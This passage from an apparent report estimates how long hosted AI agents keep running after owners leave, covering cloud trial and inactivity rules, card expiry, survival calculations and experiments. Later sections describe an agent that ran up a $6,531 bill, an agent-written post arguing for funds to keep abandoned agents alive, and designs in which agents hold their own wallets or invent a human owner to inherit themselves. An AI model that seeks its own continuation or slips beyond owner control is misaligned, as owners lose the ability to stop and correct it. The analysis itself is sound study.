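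If the owner upgrades to the paid plan, the agent is back in that position. When the credit runs out, AWS charges the owner for any further use instead of closing the account, and the owner can't reverse the upgrade. AWS says in some answers that the credit expires after six months and in others that it expires after 12. The difference matters only after an upgrade, because the free plan ends at six months anyway.

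Free credit can also hide a card that no longer works. If an owner upgrades in the first month and the credit covers the next eight, AWS may not try to collect anything until the ninth. By then the card may have expired or the bank may have closed the owner's account.

### The trials from Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google Cloud gives new customers $300 to spend within 90 days. It asks for a card at sign-up but doesn't charge it unless the customer upgrades. When the trial ends, Google closes the billing account and stops the servers. The customer then has 30 days to upgrade, and may be able to recover the data, before Google deletes it.

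The credit can't cover all the costs of a typical agent. Google Cloud doesn't let customers spend it on Gemini through AI Studio, Google's site for developers, or on other companies' models that Google offers as a managed service. An owner who wants one of these models has to pay for it separately or stay within Gemini's free tier.

Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions* offer a $200 credit for the first 30 days and free allowances of some services for 12 months. When the 30 days or the credit run out, Microsoft disables the account and its services unless the customer moves to pay-as-you-go billing, so a neglected account doesn't stay open for the full 12 months. Disabling the account starts the usual retention period of up to 90 days.

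| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | $100–200 | $200 | $300 |
| Time limit | Six months | 30 days | 90 days |
| Daily spending that uses all the credit by the time limit | $0.55–1.10 | $6.67 | $3.33 |
| Card needed at sign-up | Not usually | Yes | Yes |
| Data kept after the trial | 90 days | Up to 90 days | 30 days |

A small agent runs longest on AWS, the trial with the least credit. A server that costs $6 a month uses about 20 cents of credit a day, so it reaches the time limit at all three companies with most of the credit unspent. An agent that costs $10 a day would run for 10 to 20 days on AWS, 20 on Azure and 30 on Google Cloud.

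Suppose an owner opens an AWS free plan on 1 March, buys $100 of credit from a separate model service and turns auto-reload off. The agent spends 50 cents a day on the model and very little on the server. The $100 would last until 17 September, but AWS suspends the account on 1 September, so the agent stops with $8 of model credit unspent. If nobody upgrades the account, AWS erases the agent's files around 30 November.

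### Free allowances with no end date

Some free allowances continue after the trial ends. Google Cloud's permanent free tier includes one small server in certain US regions, and an agent running on that server could use Gemini's free tier as its model. Neither free tier has a balance that can run out, although some free services pause programs that seem idle.

Google Cloud's free server still needs an active billing account in good standing. Google Cloud closes the trial account after 90 days, so only an owner who has upgraded can keep the server longer. Similarly, AWS customers on the free plan lose access to its permanent allowances when AWS suspends their account.

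After an upgrade, even a free server can incur charges. Google Cloud includes 1 GB of outgoing data a month and charges for anything above it. An agent that sends a few large files could run up a charge of a few cents, and if the stored card no longer works, the agent could lose the server because of that unpaid charge. Google can also reduce or withdraw the free allowance with 30 days' notice, and an absent owner won't read the notice.

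## Are paid accounts closed when nobody signs in?

Google Cloud and Microsoft both delete abandoned accounts, but under their main rules an account with a running, paid-for server doesn't count as abandoned. Free services are stricter. Some stop a program after two to seven days of low activity, and an agent that is working normally can have activity that low.

A provider can judge whether an account is inactive by the owner's sign-ins, by how much computing the account's programs use, or by whether payments still arrive. If the owner of a hosted agent is absent, the account looks inactive only when the provider checks sign-ins. The agent still works every day and produces a bill every month, so a provider that checks only usage or payments can't distinguish it from an agent whose owner reads every message.

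Many rules combine these tests. According to Microsoft (2019), the owner of a personal Microsoft account normally has to sign in at least once every two years to keep it open. An account with an active subscription stays open without any sign-in, so the two-year limit does not affect a forgotten account until its subscription ends.

### Google accounts and orphaned projects

When someone signs up for Google Cloud with a personal Google account, one inactivity rule applies to the account and another to the project that contains the server.

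Google may delete a personal account that nobody has used for two years. Use includes reading an email, searching or watching a video while signed in. The policy doesn't cover accounts set up by an employer or school. Under a separate rule, though, Google may delete a school's whole organisation if every user has been inactive for two years.

Google first warns the owner, at both the account's own address and any recovery address. Spam Resource's *It Continues* (2025) reports that the email blog received a warning in April 2025 about an old test account, with a deadline of 15 October. Six months gives an owner who has lost interest plenty of time to respond, but the warning doesn't help if the owner has died.

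Google makes an exception for accounts used to buy a Google product, service or subscription that is "current or ongoing". A monthly Google Cloud bill seems to qualify, but the policy doesn't mention Google Cloud. It's less clear whether the exception covers an agent on Google Cloud's permanently free server, because its owner may never have bought anything.

The agent's project may survive even if Google deletes the account. Google Cloud calls a project orphaned when it has no owner, which can happen when Google deletes every owner's account. Nobody can open an orphaned project. Google Cloud immediately marks it for deletion and erases it about 30 days later, unless it meets one of six conditions. One is that its logs show programs calling Google's services. Another is that it has a linked billing account, which every Google Cloud server needs, including the free one.

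An agent could therefore keep running in a project that nobody can enter. Suppose its owner runs it on the free server and last uses their Google account on 1 March 2027. Google could delete the account from March 2029, leaving the project without an owner, but the linked billing account would protect the project from deletion. It is less clear whether Google would keep charging the stored card. If Google stops charging it when it deletes the account, any later bill will go unpaid, and that will stop the agent.

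A relative who deletes a dead owner's Google account could accidentally orphan the project. An administrator of the billing account can switch off billing for the project without having access to it, but the dead owner may have been the only administrator. The relative would then have to ask Google's support staff for access. The staff write to all the registered owners and wait up to a week for an answer, then ask for evidence such as the project's creation date, its settings or the last amount billed. A relative who has just learned that the agent exists probably can't supply much of this, and would find it easier to ask the bank to stop the payments.

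Company projects don't become orphaned in this way, because Google Cloud treats the organisation as an owner. If an employee leaves and the company deletes their account, an administrator can still take over the project, but the agent keeps running even if nobody does.

### Microsoft's subscriptions and tenants

Microsoft considers an Azure subscription unused after more than 12 months without usage, activity or an open support request. Licensing School's *Unused Azure Subscriptions* reports that enforcement began in November 2024. A running server counts as usage, so a subscription that hosts an agent won't be considered unused while the agent is running.

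The rule matters once the server is gone. If an owner deleted their last Azure server on 1 March 2027 and never returned, Microsoft would send a notice in early March 2028, block the subscription 30 days later and delete it 90 days after that, around the end of June.

Microsoft has a similar rule for business billing accounts, published on its documentation site for Azure in China. An account becomes inactive only if it has had no usage, sign-ins or support requests for at least 12 months. Even after Microsoft blocks the billing account, a prepaid subscription that renews automatically keeps working until something interrupts it, such as the payment method expiring. The payment card also limits how long accounts keep running at most other providers.

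Microsoft also deletes inactive tenants. A tenant is the directory that holds an organisation's users, and an Azure customer needs one even if the organisation is a single person. The limit appears to be 200 days, but accounts of what Microsoft counts during those days conflict:

- When Chim (2026), in *Reactivate azure subscription*, asked how to recover a disabled account, a moderator from Microsoft's external staff described a tenant that had been inactive for over 200 days "past the billing cycle".
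- Roberts (2025), a volunteer moderator on the same forum, described the limit as 200 days in which nobody signs in.
- Murillo (2025), in *Making a purchase?*, quotes an email in which Microsoft threatened to delete an account after 200 inactive days unless its owner bought something within about two months. Murillo was puzzled, because he already paid for Microsoft 365.

If Roberts is right, an agent on Azure could lose its tenant about seven months after its owner's last sign-in, even if every bill is paid. The other two reports suggest that Microsoft checks for purchases rather than sign-ins, which fits better with its written rule for billing accounts. Murillo's case doesn't necessarily contradict this, because his subscription may have been under a different tenant from the one in the email. A paying customer is probably safe, but forum answers are weak evidence for a rule that ends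 in permanent deletion.

After Microsoft blocks a tenant, an administrator has 20 days to ask for it back, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Baumgarten (2026). After that, Microsoft deletes it.

Blocking an unused tenant can affect an agent that runs somewhere else. 刘 (2026) reported that a block had cut off an app registration, the record that lets a program access Microsoft 365 mail and calendars through Microsoft Graph. An owner might have created a free tenant just for that registration and run the agent on a server rented from DigitalOcean. If Microsoft blocked the tenant, the agent might lose access to the owner's mail but continue its other jobs.

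### AWS

The AWS customer agreement lets AWS suspend a customer for reasons that include security risks, suspected fraud, unpaid bills and insolvency, but not a lack of sign-ins. AWS can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so it could close a dormant account, though it has little reason to while the customer keeps paying.

AWS requires every account to have a valid email address. If the owner signed up with Gmail and Google deletes the unused Gmail account after two years, the AWS account no longer has a working address and AWS's warnings can't be delivered. The server would probably keep running until something else went wrong, and then the owner or their heirs would hear nothing about it.

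AWS's contract doesn't cover DigitalOcean, OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their own terms. A rule requiring regular sign-ins would affect hosted agents more at a model company than at a server host, because once an agent has its access key, its owner has little reason to visit the model company's website again, even if they use the agent every day.

### Free services are stricter

A provider loses money on a free program that nobody uses, so it has more reason to stop a free program than a paid one. The table gives the limits at five services.

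| Service | What the provider looks at | Limit | What happens | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, free servers | Processor, network and, on some servers, memory use | All below 20% over 7 days | Oracle may reclaim the server | June 2026 |
| GitHub, public repositories | Activity in the repository | None for 60 days | Scheduled jobs stop | Undated |
| Supabase, free plan | Requests to the database | Too few over 7 days | The project pauses | Undated, online in August 2026 |
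| Hugging Face, free Spaces | Requests from visitors | None for 48 hours | The program sleeps until the next visit | Undated, online in June 2026 |
| Appwrite, free plan | Development work on the project | None for 7 days | The project pauses; deletion follows after 90 days | February and June 2026 |

#### Oracle

Oracle's rule is the most likely to flag a working hosted agent as idle. Oracle's documentation, as shared by ndsipa_pomu in *Oracle Cloud halving always free resources on the 15th June* (2026), defines a server as idle if its resource use stays low for a week. The 95th percentile of processor use must be under 20%, which means the processor was busier than that for no more than about eight hours in the week. Network use must also be below 20%, and so must memory use on Oracle's Arm servers.

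A typical agent could easily meet all three conditions. The model does the heavy computing on another company's machines, and the agent mostly waits for replies and exchanges small amounts of text. If its software fits on the $6 server with 1 GB of memory, it would use at most about 8% of the memory on a free Oracle server with 12 GB.

In *OCI wants to reclaim my idle Always Free instances*, a customer complained that Oracle had called two servers idle although they ran 24 hours a day. Oracle had sent a similar warning about three months earlier and shut the servers down on the date it gave. The customer took "idle" to mean switched off, but Oracle was measuring how heavily the servers were used.

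Oracle doesn't promise to reclaim every idle server, so an agent might keep running for years or stop within weeks. Under an earlier notice quoted by 51sec, accounts that had upgraded to pay-as-you-go billing were exempt, and owners could restart a server that Oracle had stopped.

#### Scheduled jobs and small projects

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, can also run jobs on a schedule, so a simple agent may not need a rented server. In a public repository (a project whose code anyone can read), GitHub disables scheduled jobs after 60 days without activity, according to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*. The jobs' own runs can't count as activity, because a daily job would then never reach the limit. An agent that only sends a morning summary would therefore stop about two months after the last change to its repository.

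Supabase hosts databases, which some agents use as memory. According to Supabase's *Project Pausing*, a few requests a day are typically enough for a free project to count as active, so an agent that consults its memory every day probably keeps its database running. An agent that runs only on Sundays might find its database paused. Supabase emails the owner about a week before pausing a project and allows a year to restore it. As recently as April 2026, the limit was 90 days, after which owners had to download a backup and move it to a new project, according to Supabase's *How To Restore Project After 90-Day Pause*.

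Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hosts small programs called Spaces. A free Space sleeps after 48 hours of inactivity and wakes when someone visits it, according to Hugging Face's *Using GPU Spaces*. In an older version of the site's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the 48 hours run from the last request, so a program that works in the background without visitors would also go to sleep. This rule may now affect few new agents. In July 2026 a teacher reported in *Gradio SDK now marked as “Paid” when creating a new Space* that new free accounts could no longer create a common type of Space. By August users were protesting in *Official Community Complaint* that Hugging Face had removed its free general-purpose servers without warning.

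Appwrite, which provides databases and other services for apps, pauses a free project after seven days without development activity, according to its *Free plan update* (2026). A paused project runs no scheduled jobs, so an agent could be busy every hour and still stop a week after its owner last worked on it. Since 29 June 2026, Appwrite has also deleted projects that stay paused for 90 days (*Paused free projects are deleted after 90 days*, 2026), so an abandoned agent's data would last about 97 days after the owner's last work.

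Paying removes the inactivity limit at most of these services. Supabase and Appwrite never pause paid projects for inactivity, and a Space on paid Hugging Face hardware runs indefinitely unless its owner chooses otherwise. An agent that may be lost within days on a free plan can therefore run for years if its owner pays a few dollars a month and forgets about it.

### When a person has to respond

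A paid account can still stop because its provider needs something that only the owner can do.

Abuse complaints are the most urgent. If nobody installs security updates on a server, an intruder may take it over and use it to attack other machines. Google Cloud then emails the project's owner, who must fix the problem immediately. If nobody does, Google Cloud may suspend the project, shutting down everything running in it, and after nine months marks it for deletion. AWS can suspend a customer for creating a security risk as quickly as for an unpaid bill. The same would apply if the agent caused the complaint, for instance by sending unwanted messages.

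Identity checks can also require the owner to act. Google Cloud suspends billing accounts when it suspects fraud, and the owner may have to submit documents or enter a verification code to restore them. An owner who has lost the phone that receives the codes may be unable to pass the check, even if they notice the problem.

Customers usually don't have to respond when a provider changes its contract. AWS can post new terms on its website, and customers accept them by continuing to use its services, which presumably includes leaving a server switched on. It can raise prices in much the same way, with 30 days' notice. But if AWS withdraws a feature, the owner may have to move the agent to something else. AWS normally gives at least 12 months' notice, which only helps if someone reads it.

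If a provider made people complete a new security step at login, it wouldn't affect a running server, because the server doesn't log in to the owner's account. But if a model service cancelled old access keys, the agent would stop at its next request until somebody gave it a new key.

Oracle, for example, made a change to its free servers that needed owners' attention. On 15 June 2026 it halved the free allowance on its Arm servers to two processor cores and 12 GB of memory, so OpenClaw's figures are out of date. Oracle sent customers no notice, according to InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026). On free accounts, it shut down servers above the new limit until their owners resized them by hand. An agent on a full-size free server would have stopped that month, however busy it was, and would have stayed off if its owner was absent.

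### Should owners have to confirm that they still want the service?

PythonAnywhere, which hosts small programs, makes free-plan users click a "Renew" button every three months, according to a reply in *Official Community Complaint*. A server host or model company could ask paying customers for a similar confirmation and pause the services of those who don't respond.

Such a rule would put a limit on how long an agent can run without its owner. If the owner's attention ends at a random point between two confirmations, then:

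average time until the pause = (time between confirmations / 2) + notice period

If owners had to confirm every year, with a month's notice, a forgotten agent would run for about seven more months on average and 13 at most. If they had to confirm every three months, it would run for two and a half more months on average and four at most. By comparison, customers in the subscription study by Einav, Klopack and Mahoney paid for about 21 months longer than attentive customers would have, and payments can continue for years after an owner dies.

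Closing paid accounts when nobody signs in would also save the owners or their heirs money, and it could improve security. Microsoft says it deletes unused Azure subscriptions because they can increase the security risks to an account, but it exempts any subscription with usage. That exemption covers unattended servers that are still running, which an intruder can use straight away. Google's *Updating our inactive account policies* gives a privacy reason for the company's two-year rule, saying that it limits how long Google keeps personal information that nobody is using.

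The main objection is that people who want a service will sometimes fail to confirm it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about software, points out that people can easily forget old accounts, miss the emails and find out too late that their data has gone. He had just found a three-year-old database of his own at PlanetScale, a host that had retired its free plan more than a year earlier. If a provider with 100,000 customers asked each of them once a year and 1% accidentally missed the request, it would switch off 1,000 wanted servers a year, including some that run a shop or make backups.

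Getting a service back can also be hard. Tikkanen (2026) reports in *This tenant has been blocked due to inactivity* that he couldn't sign in to Azure to ask for help, and that Microsoft's phone lines only directed him to a password recovery page.

Some accounts are also needed even when nobody signs in to them. Bayton (2023) reports that Google exempted from deletion the accounts that connect a company's Android devices to its management system. A company might set up such an account once and not think about it for years, but deleting it could disrupt every device that depends on it.

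Providers have a financial reason not to ask customers whether they want to keep their accounts, since some would cancel. The simulation by Einav and colleagues suggests that asking every two years would cost providers little, but asking every six months would cost them far more. A provider that asked often would lose income that its competitors kept, so companies are unlikely to do so unless a law or an industry agreement requires it.

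Much of the harm from a missed confirmation comes from deletion. If the provider only paused the server and kept its data for a year, as Supabase does with free projects, an owner who missed the emails would lose some days of service and could then restart the server. Pausing would still be too risky for a hospital's alarm system or a busy shop, but it seems reasonable for a personal agent, which can send messages and spend money unchecked.

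## How long does a hosted agent survive without its owner?

A small hosted agent with auto-reload on could run for about two years, until its owner's card expires. With auto-reload off and $10 of credit, it would stop in about three weeks. Both figures are calculations. The little published data on agents left running covers small numbers of them over weeks or months, and the people who published it usually kept looking after the agents.

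### The inputs

The estimates use the small agent from the first section, with a $6 server and 50 cents a day of model use. In the table below, documented inputs come from a provider or news report, inferred inputs follow from documented ones, and assumed inputs are plausible guesses. "Low" and "high" refer to running time, so heavy spending is in the low column.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
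|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-plan limit | 7 days of too little activity | 90-day trial | Two years without using the account | Documented |
| Model spending per day | $5 | $0.50 | $0.10 | Assumed |
| Prepaid credit | $10 | $10 | $100, with a one-year expiry | Amounts assumed, expiry documented |
| Time left on the card | 5 months | 2 years | 3 years 7 months | Inferred |
| Card updates | Work once | Work once | Always work | Assumed |
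| Wait before the host stops an unpaid server | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days | 1 and 14 days documented at small hosts, 30 assumed |
| A dead owner's money | $6,000, with other bills of $1,500 a month | $6,000, with other bills of $500 a month | Enough for four years | Amounts assumed, four years documented in one case |

The card figures assume that the card is valid for four years and that the owner stored it at a random point in that period. The low and high values leave out the shortest 10% and the longest 10% of the possible times.

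### Five cases

An agent stops when any of its essential services stops. The table applies this rule to cases where the owner does nothing, so nobody cancels, pays a late bill or enters a new card.

| Case | Low | Middle | High | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | 1 week | 3 months | 2 years or more | Usually the server |
| Prepaid model credit, no auto-reload | 2 days | 20 days | 1 year | The model service |
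| Auto-reload, card expires without an update | 5 months | 2 years | 3 years 7 months | The server at a strict host, the model at a patient one |
| Auto-reload, card updated | 4 years 5 months | 6 years | No limit from the card | The company that misses an update |
| Dead owner, bank account pays until empty | 4 months | 1 year | 4 years | The service whose charge finds too little money |

The middle figure for a free plan is the length of Google Cloud's trial, which is between Microsoft's 30 days and AWS's six months. The high figure is for an owner who has upgraded their Google Cloud account but uses only its free server and Gemini's free tier. Google may delete a personal account after two years without use, though the agent could keep running after that.

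An agent on prepaid credit runs until the credit is used up or expires, unless the payment for its server fails first. The high figure is for a nearly idle agent, whose credit expires after a year.

When a card expires at the end of a month, the next day's server charge fails, while the remaining model credit lasts another 10 to 30 days. If the host waits 14 days before stopping the server, the server stops before the credit runs out about three times in four. If the host waits more than 30 days, the credit runs out first. Either way, the agent runs for at most one more month, which hardly changes a figure of two years.

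The low and middle figures for the updated card apply if both companies receive the details of the first replacement card and at least one misses the second. One successful update adds four years to the time left on the old card. Few programs run for six years without maintenance, so the six-year figure shows only that the card is no longer the main limit.

In the middle estimate for an owner who has died, the account starts with $6,000 and loses $521 a month, so it lasts eleven and a half months. The remaining model credit may add a couple of weeks. When the account is nearly empty, the order of the last charges matters. If it holds $8, a $6 server charge goes through but a $10 credit reload fails. The high estimate is based on Pia Farrenkopf, a Michigan woman whose automatic payments continued for up to four years after her death. A relative's phone call to the bank could shorten any of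 these times to weeks.

### When the owner may cancel

A living owner might notice the charge and cancel it. If a constant share *c* of the remaining owners cancels each month, the share still paying after *t* months is:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *c*)*ᵗ*

In their subscription study, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney found that services lost an average of about 2% of their subscribers in an ordinary month. If owners cancelled at a constant 2% a month, half would have cancelled after about 34 months, and the mean time to cancellation would be 50 months. The mean is higher because a few owners would keep paying for a very long time.

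In the study, losses rose to 8% a month around the time a bank replaced a card. The next table shows what happens if the cancellation rate is 8% in the 24th month and 2% in every other month. The last column returns to a constant 2% but adds a card that expires within four years and that nobody updates.

| Months since the owner's last attention | 2% every month | 2%, with 8% in month 24 | 2%, and a card that isn't updated |
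|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 78% | 59% |
| 24 | 62% | 58% | 31% |
| 36 | 48% | 45% | 12% |
| 48 | 38% | 36% | 0% |
| 60 | 30% | 28% | 0% |

One month of card replacement, with losses at 8%, lowers the median survival time from 34 months to about 31. In the study, losses stayed at 8% for two months, which would lower the median to 28. If the card expires at a random time and isn't updated, the median falls much further, to about 15 months with cancellations of 2% a month, compared with two years from card expiry alone.

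The study's 2% is a share of the original customers, but the curve in the table applies it to the customers who remain, which makes cancellation slower. If 2% of the original group leaves every month, half are gone after 25 months and all after 50. The curve probably overstates how many customers remain over the first two years.

Over longer periods, a constant 2% monthly cancellation rate may underestimate how many owners keep paying, because owners differ. Suppose 70% of owners cancel at 3% a month and the other 30% never look at their bills. After two years, 64% are still paying, close to the 62% in the table. After ten years, 32% are still paying, compared with 9% at a constant 2%. It would be hard to distinguish the two cases with only two years of data, and the agents that run longest would be those whose owners never look at their bills.

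A cloud bill also differs from an ordinary subscription, so the curve is only a rough guide to forgetful owners, and it doesn't cover owners who have died.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better information would help. Each row changes one input in the middle cases above.

| Change | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|
| Turn auto-reload off, with $10 of credit | 2 years | 20 days |
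| One card update reaches both companies | 2 years | 6 years |
| Raise model spending from $0.50 to $5 a day, auto-reload off | 20 days | 2 days |
| Raise model spending from $0.50 to $5 a day, auto-reload on | 2 years | About 2 years, if the owner doesn't react |
| Raise a dead owner's other bills from $500 to $1,500 a month | 1 year | 4 months |
| The host waits 30 days to stop the server instead of 1 | 2 years | Less than a month longer |

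Auto-reload has the largest effect on how long a hosted agent runs without its owner, extending the time from weeks to years. Card renewal has the second-largest effect, and the evidence on it is the weakest of all the inputs.

If an agent runs on a fixed balance, spending ten times as fast uses up the balance in a tenth of the time. With auto-reload on, spending more doesn't change when the card expires, but it raises the monthly cost from $21 to $156, so the owner is more likely to notice.

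After an owner dies, the other bills paid from their account usually affect how long the agent runs more than the agent's own cost does. With no other bills, $6,000 would pay for the small agent for almost 24 years, so the card would fail long before the money ran out. The same amount would pay for an agent that costs $156 a month for a little over three years. With another $500 a month in bills, the money would last eleven and a half months with the small agent and nine months with the more expensive one.

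The host's waiting period matters less for an agent on auto-reload than for one whose first server bill fails, or for anyone trying to recover an agent's data.

### A $6,531 bill on a hobby network

Very high spending can end an agent within days. One example comes from DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet's main routes. On 9 May 2026, an account that introduced itself as an AI agent asked the administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It gave a deadline of the following week, when the access key for its owner's AWS account would expire. The administrators told it to read the registration guide.

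*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a first-hand account from a participant in the DN42 network, reports that an operator shut down an agent after 24 hours and received an AWS bill for $6,531.30. If the agent ran up the whole bill in that time, it cost about $272 an hour. The small agent in this section's estimates would take 26 years to cost as much.

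Few people can ignore a bill of this size, so the cost probably would bring most owners back, but this case is weaker evidence of that than it looks. Lan Tian describes the shutdown before the bill, so the operator may have acted for another reason. The agent had also been attracting attention in the network's chat channel, where participants made fun of it and tried to catch it in tarpits, traps that waste an automated program's time. And this owner had set the task a few days earlier, so they weren't absent in the way that a forgetful or dead owner is.

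If nobody had come back, the agent would probably have stopped for lack of money, since an account with $6,000 in it could not have paid even this bill. However, AWS normally charges after the month ends, so an agent started on 9 May might have kept spending until early June before a charge failed, unless AWS stepped in sooner. An expensive agent on postpaid billing can therefore run up a very large debt in a short time.

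### Agents that people have left running

The most detailed record of OpenClaw agents running on a budget is *OpenLife*, a study from Japan. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with no assigned task for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as the agent's death.

The agents began with a fixed balance of $600 and were meant to run until it was gone. None earned enough to continue before its money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. At that rate of spending, $600 would last an agent 40 days.

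The agents' own earnings made almost no difference. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had compiled and put up for sale. At $15 a day, that pays for eight hours. Masumori and colleagues say the agents earned so little because they weren't yet good at sustained work of their own choosing and because the internet gives them few ways to earn. Phone checks and CAPTCHAs shut agents out of many services.

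This is the closest thing to a test of the running-time formula for an agent on prepaid credit, and the result fits the formula, since the balance ran down and nothing replaced it. But people created the accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. An abandoned agent would get far less help, so the result doesn't show how long an agent survives without its owner.

The experiment also shows how much one setting can change the cost of running an agent. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals to check whether it has anything to do. Early in the experiment, the researchers had set the interval to five minutes, and one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. Each wake-up cost a few cents. At three cents, waking every five minutes costs $8.64 a day, while waking every 30 minutes, OpenClaw's default, costs $1.44. A $10 credit would last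 little more than a day at the five-minute setting and almost a week at the default.

So the assumed 50 cents a day may be low for an agent that wakes around the clock. A blog published under the name of one of the agents, samiopenlife, gives its budget as $30 a day, twice the allowance in the paper. The paper is the better source, since the researchers controlled the budget. *agent funding framework* (mycel, 2026), a guide also published under an AI agent's name, gives only about 34 cents a day for an agent that wakes every 30 minutes, or less than a cent per wake-up. The choice of model and the amount of text it reads each time could account for much of the difference.

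mycel also offers a survival curve for 27 agents on a network called daimon. All of them survived their first 10 cycles of activity, about 60% were alive during cycles 11 to 30, about 30% during cycles 31 to 60, and about 15% after that. The guide attributes most of the losses to operators who ran out of patience before the agents earned anything. With only 27 agents, 15% is about four, and the guide gives round numbers without the underlying records. It is best read as a claim that owners often give up on agents early.

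There is some support for that in build or die's *The Graveyard*, a public list of agents that have stopped. The site makes agents pay their way from a deposit. In May 2026 it listed 66 stopped agents, and the first 20 entries break down as follows:

| Cause given | Agents | Range of cycles | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget exhausted | 6 | 152–950 | about 212 |
| User killed | 5 | 7–239 | 36 |
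| None given | 9 | 5–653 | 67 |

Owners shut down almost as many agents as ran out of budget, and usually much earlier. These owners were paying attention, though. The site measures lifespans in cycles, not days, so a long life on this list might be a few weeks or only a few days. The 20 entries aren't a random sample either, so the table can't provide a monthly cancellation rate for the survival curve.

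### Causes that can end an agent sooner

Scheduled work can stop even when the server and the model service are both available. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents around the clock on rented virtual machines for *Agents of Chaos*. Scheduled jobs often failed, and a person often had to notice the failure and restart the job or prompt the agent by hand, until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February fixed the fault. If the same fault affected an abandoned agent, its owner could keep paying for it after it had stopped doing its scheduled work.

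Even when the jobs worked, the agents in that study seldom set them up unless their owners told them to. They tended to ask for instructions instead of continuing alone. An abandoned agent of this kind may sit almost idle, which makes its credit last longer.

In one test described by Shapira and colleagues, a request to monitor a file left two background scripts running in endless loops. In another, two agents exchanged messages for about an hour before ending the jobs that kept the conversation going. Unusual activity can prompt an owner to check on an agent before any bill arrives. One owner in the study shut down an agent in a panic, wrongly believing that it was stuck in an endless exchange with another.

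An access key can expire, as the DN42 agent's was due to do within about a week. A model company can retire the model named in the agent's settings, and requests then fail until somebody chooses another. None of these studies measured how often such faults happen to unattended agents, so the estimates leave them out. The longest figures in the scenario table are therefore the least reliable, because a fault has more time to occur in six years than in 20 days.

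### Does the agent die or only go bankrupt?

A post by astral100, an account presented as an AI agent, argues that an agent stops when its operator abandons it. The hosting company has a billing relationship with a person and doesn't know that the agent exists. When that relationship lapses, the program stops, and the agent's accumulated context and social ties are lost.

This fairly describes what happens once a host suspends an account, but it leaves out the time between the owner's departure and the first failed charge, which can be years. The post's main example, an agent called Cassi, doesn't fill that gap because its operator shut it down on purpose over security concerns and kept its memory files. A deliberate shutdown can take minutes, while an owner who merely forgets an agent leaves every payment in place.

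In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) start from the opposite claim, that an agent on a blockchain "can only go bankrupt". It freezes when its wallet can no longer pay and revives when anyone adds money, even decades later. The paper is speculative design, built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, so its scenes aren't evidence about present-day agents. But people have already tried the arrangement it describes.

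In that arrangement, the agent holds its own cryptocurrency and rents computing power from a network that doesn't require a named customer. A sealed area of the processor can hold the wallet's keys, so that even the person who set up the agent can't extract them. The blockchain company Autonomys describes such an agent, which moves money from its wallet to its server balance whenever its credits run low, so nobody has to schedule the payments. Users can also send it contributions.

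The running time then depends on the wallet:

days left = wallet balance / (daily costs − daily income)

An agent that pays its costs from its own wallet won't run out of money as long as its income matches those costs. If it earns nothing, $1,000 lasts about 67 days at $15 a day. The owner's card and bank account don't affect this, and neither does the owner's death, because there is no bank to notify of it.

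#### What happened at Spore.fun

Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun as a real example. Launched in December 2024, it let AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and pay for their servers with the proceeds. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for about four months, using the agents' social media posts, blockchain records and interviews with two developers.

An agent could create offspring once the total value of its token reached $500,000. If it missed that target within a set period, such as 14 days, it was programmed to self-destruct and send any remaining money to a common fund. The original agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original was still running. Its wallet held $114,072, enough to last about 21 years at $15 a day if its holdings kept their value.

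One agent had money for years, while its descendants were all gone. Traders with automated programs had made survival harder by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared. Spore.fun agents could also end without going bankrupt, because the rules made unsuccessful agents destroy themselves. Adding money to the wallet later might not bring one back.

#### Which view fits which arrangement

astral100's account fits an agent on an ordinary rented server after the owner shuts it down or the payments fail. Hu and Fangting's fits an agent that controls its own money and buys all its essential services with it. Many agents could fall between the two. If an agent pays for its model from a crypto wallet but runs on a server charged to its owner's card, it still stops when the card fails, however full the wallet is.

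Agents that don't use a blockchain can also be revived. A late payment may restart an Azure server automatically, as long as Microsoft hasn't deleted the data. A wallet doesn't guarantee revival if the host deletes an unpaid server at once, as Runpod does when the customer has no separate storage disk. In both arrangements, the agent runs again only if its files still exist when the money arrives and something restarts the program.

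The two works also propose different remedies. astral100 wants a fund to keep an abandoned agent running while other people or agents look for someone to take it over. A rule that pauses an agent when its owner fails to confirm would do the opposite. For the small agent, which costs about 70 cents a day, a $100 fund would add about 143 days. astral100 concedes that continued running would preserve an agent's faults along with its useful history, and acknowledges standing to benefit from the scheme.

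Hu and Fangting imagine a rule that every blockchain agent must have a human owner and a named heir. A registry would record the owner's death, and the heir would have a limited time to claim the agent before the community voted for somebody else. They then describe ways to defeat the rule. An attacker might have a living owner declared dead to take the agent, or hide a real death and keep collecting the agent's income. An agent might also invent a human owner and inherit itself. Hu and Fangting propose more checks on who is alive and who is human, but conclude that each new check gives attackers something else to forge.
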